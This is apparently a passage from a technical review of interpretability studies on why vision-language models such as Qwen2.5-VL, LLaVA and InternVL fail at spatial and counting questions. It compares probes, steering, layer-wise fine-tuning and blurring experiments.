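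Training can fix an error in layers that didn't cause it. The early and middle layers may have learned to route an existing answer, as Gazak and colleagues believe, or to compare red and blue positions for the first time. The models generalised poorly from their training, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. New colours lowered accuracy by 11 to 30 points, and swapping the roles of red and blue lowered it by 17 to 26 points in three models. After training only on Cartesian pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93% on those, but its score on polar pictures only went from 51% to 52%. Its accuracy on rotations was still at chance after training on 1,000 of them.

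The failure to gain much from training the last layers is also hard to explain if the answer is already there. If a direction *p* at the final token reliably separated left from right, a very small change to a weight matrix could in principle connect it to the answer words:

W′ = W + (w_left − w_right)pᵀ

Here *w* is the direction that raises each word's score. This change has rank 1, which is within the rank 32 that training allowed. Yet training the last five layers recovered at most 17% of the gain from training the whole language model. Either the training failed to find this solution, or the signal the probe found holds only within one kind of task.

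### Probes that succeed when the answer ignores the image

In Sophon, nothing in the question favours one direction over another, but in questions about photographs, the objects' names often suggest an answer. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* how this can distort a diagnosis. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, then repeated the questions with a plain grey image.

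| Question | Probe at the final token (%) | Accuracy, real image (%) | Accuracy, grey image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| In front or behind | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The middle row looks like a case where information arrives but goes unused. Steering doesn't confirm this. Amplifying the above-below signal raised accuracy from 59% to 79% without any training, but the same change raised accuracy by 19 points with the grey image, almost as much as the 21 points with the real one. It must therefore have strengthened a tendency that didn't depend on the picture. The model got about 99% of the questions right when the answer was "above" but only about 40% when it was "below".

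Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe was detecting this preference for "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because a preference that applies equally to every question doesn't distinguish objects that are above from those that are below. The probe may have used the objects' names, since a lamp is usually above a table. It may also have detected information from the image that the model didn't use. Training the same probe on grey images would show how much the names contribute.

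The model fails on depth questions in a way that the four points of loss don't cover. It does worse than chance with the image and close to chance without it, so information from the image reaches the answer but shifts it toward the wrong option. Black images, noise and photographs that didn't match the question produced the same pattern. Liao and colleagues report similar results across fourteen VLMs of 2 to 27 billion parameters, and found that the reversal for depth emerges in the larger models of a family.

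The finding for "above" and "below" doesn't hold on every test. On CV-Bench, mirroring the rows in the encoder's position code changed about half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct up-down answers, so the model was using the image there.

### When a stored position affects the answer

Wang and Xu approached the problem from the other end, in the steering tests described earlier, where ten models chose which quarter of a photograph contained an object. If *C* is the average vector at the object's word for each quarter, their change to that word's vector was

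h ← h + 5(C_target − C_source)

The effect was measured as how many more answers switched to the target quarter than with random vectors of the same length. When the prompt asked for only a letter, the largest effect was 33 percentage points in Janus-Pro-7B and 9 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Many answers stayed the same even though the change was five times the natural difference between quarters. The models may also get the position by routes that bypass the object's word.

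With the instruction to think step by step, no additional answers switched in InternVL3-8B, but the target letter's score still rose by 0.42. The information reached the answer scores but was too weak to change the model's choice.

The effect also depends on the prompt's wording. Prompts that asked the models to describe where they saw the object before answering restored the effect in all ten. In Janus-Pro-7B it reached 40 points, which Wang and Xu describe as 5.8 times the effect of the letter-only prompt. That comparison uses the layer that worked best for the descriptive prompt. At each prompt's own best layer, the effect is 40 points for the descriptive prompt and 33 for the letter-only prompt.

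All these figures come from the first token after the prompt. Wang and Xu also let the models write complete answers. When the prompt asked for only a letter, steering towards wrong quarters lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 points in nine of the ten models. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, steering lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three models that could still answer reasonably well, even though it had almost no effect on the first token. Reasoning evidently doesn't prevent the stored position from influencing the final answer. In Janus-Pro-7B, by contrast, steering strongly affected the first token but didn't change the accuracy of the written answers.

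Under step-by-step prompting, disabling one attention head in layer 27 of InternVL3-8B partly restored the immediate effect, by 6 points on 100 questions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had no comparable head.

### Tracing errors in LLaVA and Llama

Kang and colleagues investigated the stage at which LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B go wrong on photographs from COCO-spatial. They compared the positions stored at the two objects' words with the objects' true positions. In both models, the stored positions were wrong more often when the answer was wrong. This suggests that many errors arise before the model compares the positions, and that the comparison itself reflects the stored positions.

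To separate the encoder from the transfer to the words, they blurred either the object or one of several other places in the picture. They then calculated

sensitivity = minᵣ P(correct | place r blurred) − P(correct | object blurred)

A high value means that blurring the object does more damage than blurring any other place. In LLaVA, the values were lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so Kang and colleagues suspect that its encoder failed to detect the object when the answer was wrong. They found no such difference in Llama, where they suspect the problem lies in the transfer from the image to the words. They call these conclusions preliminary.

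The blurring test can't cleanly separate the two stages. When a model answers wrongly, the correct option already has a low probability, so blurring the object can't lower it much further. And if attention from the word "dog" goes to the wrong patches, the answer will depend on other parts of the picture even if the encoder represents the dog perfectly. A probe on the encoder's vectors for the same photographs would test the diagnosis for LLaVA more directly. For Llama, researchers could insert the correct positions at the object words and measure how many errors disappear.

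### Simple shapes and counts

The idea that VLMs underuse their encoders was already current in 2024. *Vision Language Models Are Blind*, published that year by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, studied VLMs on simple two-dimensional figures. Probes showed that the encoders contained information that the models failed to report. A later version of the paper has the subtitle "Failing to translate detailed visual features into words", which describes that result more accurately than "blind".

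Gazak and colleagues relate their work to three studies from 2025. Stephanie Fu and colleagues found that VLMs did much worse on visual tasks than their encoders' vectors would allow. Benlin Liu and colleagues found that visual representations in fine-tuned models did worse than those from the original SigLIP encoder, which suggests that information is lost after the encoder. Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues studied scatter plots with LLaVA-OneVision models and could read individual points' coordinates from the encoder, but this information did not reach the language model in usable form.

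That last result may be compatible with Sophon, where information about left and right survives in the same family of models, because the two tasks need different information. If the projector blurs each point's position by a random amount, the average position of 45 points is √45, or about 6.7, times as precise as that of a single point, so the direction of a shift could survive a loss that makes individual coordinates unreadable. Similarly, Cui and colleagues' probe found the order of three squares just after the projector, but this doesn't guarantee that finer details survive.

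The evidence on counts comes from several models and is incomplete. The probes by Vo and colleagues on animals' legs and by Pang and colleagues on Go stones suggest that information about the separate objects survives encoding, but not that the network ever contains a correct total.

Che and colleagues' patching showed where Qwen2.5-VL-7B passes the number from the image tokens to the final token, but not whether the number was already wrong by then. Patching vectors from a correctly counted picture into the run on a miscounted picture with the same number of dots would show this. If patching the image tokens corrected the answer before the transfer but not after it, the error must have arisen before the number reached the final token.

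### Why the diagnoses disagree

Three studies attribute LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors to different causes. Kang and colleagues attribute them to its encoder, Chen and colleagues to its attention, and Ma and colleagues to how its language model handles the answer options. These explanations can all be right, because the studies used different pictures. Ma and colleagues selected simple scenes in which a probe could already find the relation, so the model's errors had to arise later. Kang and colleagues used photographs that are harder to encode, and in some of them the objects themselves are difficult to find.

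The results also depend on which vectors are tested. In Sophon, the red and blue sets spread over much of the picture, so even an average over all patches should preserve their relative positions. But Michalkiewicz and colleagues showed with probes on SigLIP that averaging can hide a small target. Researchers who tested only a single vector for the image would have blamed the encoder for that loss. CLIP's errors illustrate the opposite risk, because its pooled vectors contain colour-shape pairings that its matching score doesn't use.

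Probes also have the advantage of being trained on labelled examples of the exact task, while the VLM answers without such training. On Sophon, training on 1,000 examples brought three of the four VLMs to between 82% and 86%, about as high as the probes at the final token. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect this difference in training rather than answers that the untrained model encoded but failed to output. A fairer comparison would train the probe and the VLM on the same examples and test both on new colours and coordinate systems.

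The interventions in these studies support narrower claims than the studies' main conclusions. Wang and Xu changed stored positions and showed that they affect answers. Liao and colleagues removed the image and showed which answers depend on it. Gazak and colleagues cancelled learned changes and showed where fine-tuning had its effect, but their claim that untrained models already have the answer rests on probes. Kang and colleagues intervened to show that spatial IDs matter, but they diagnosed the errors by comparing right answers with wrong ones.
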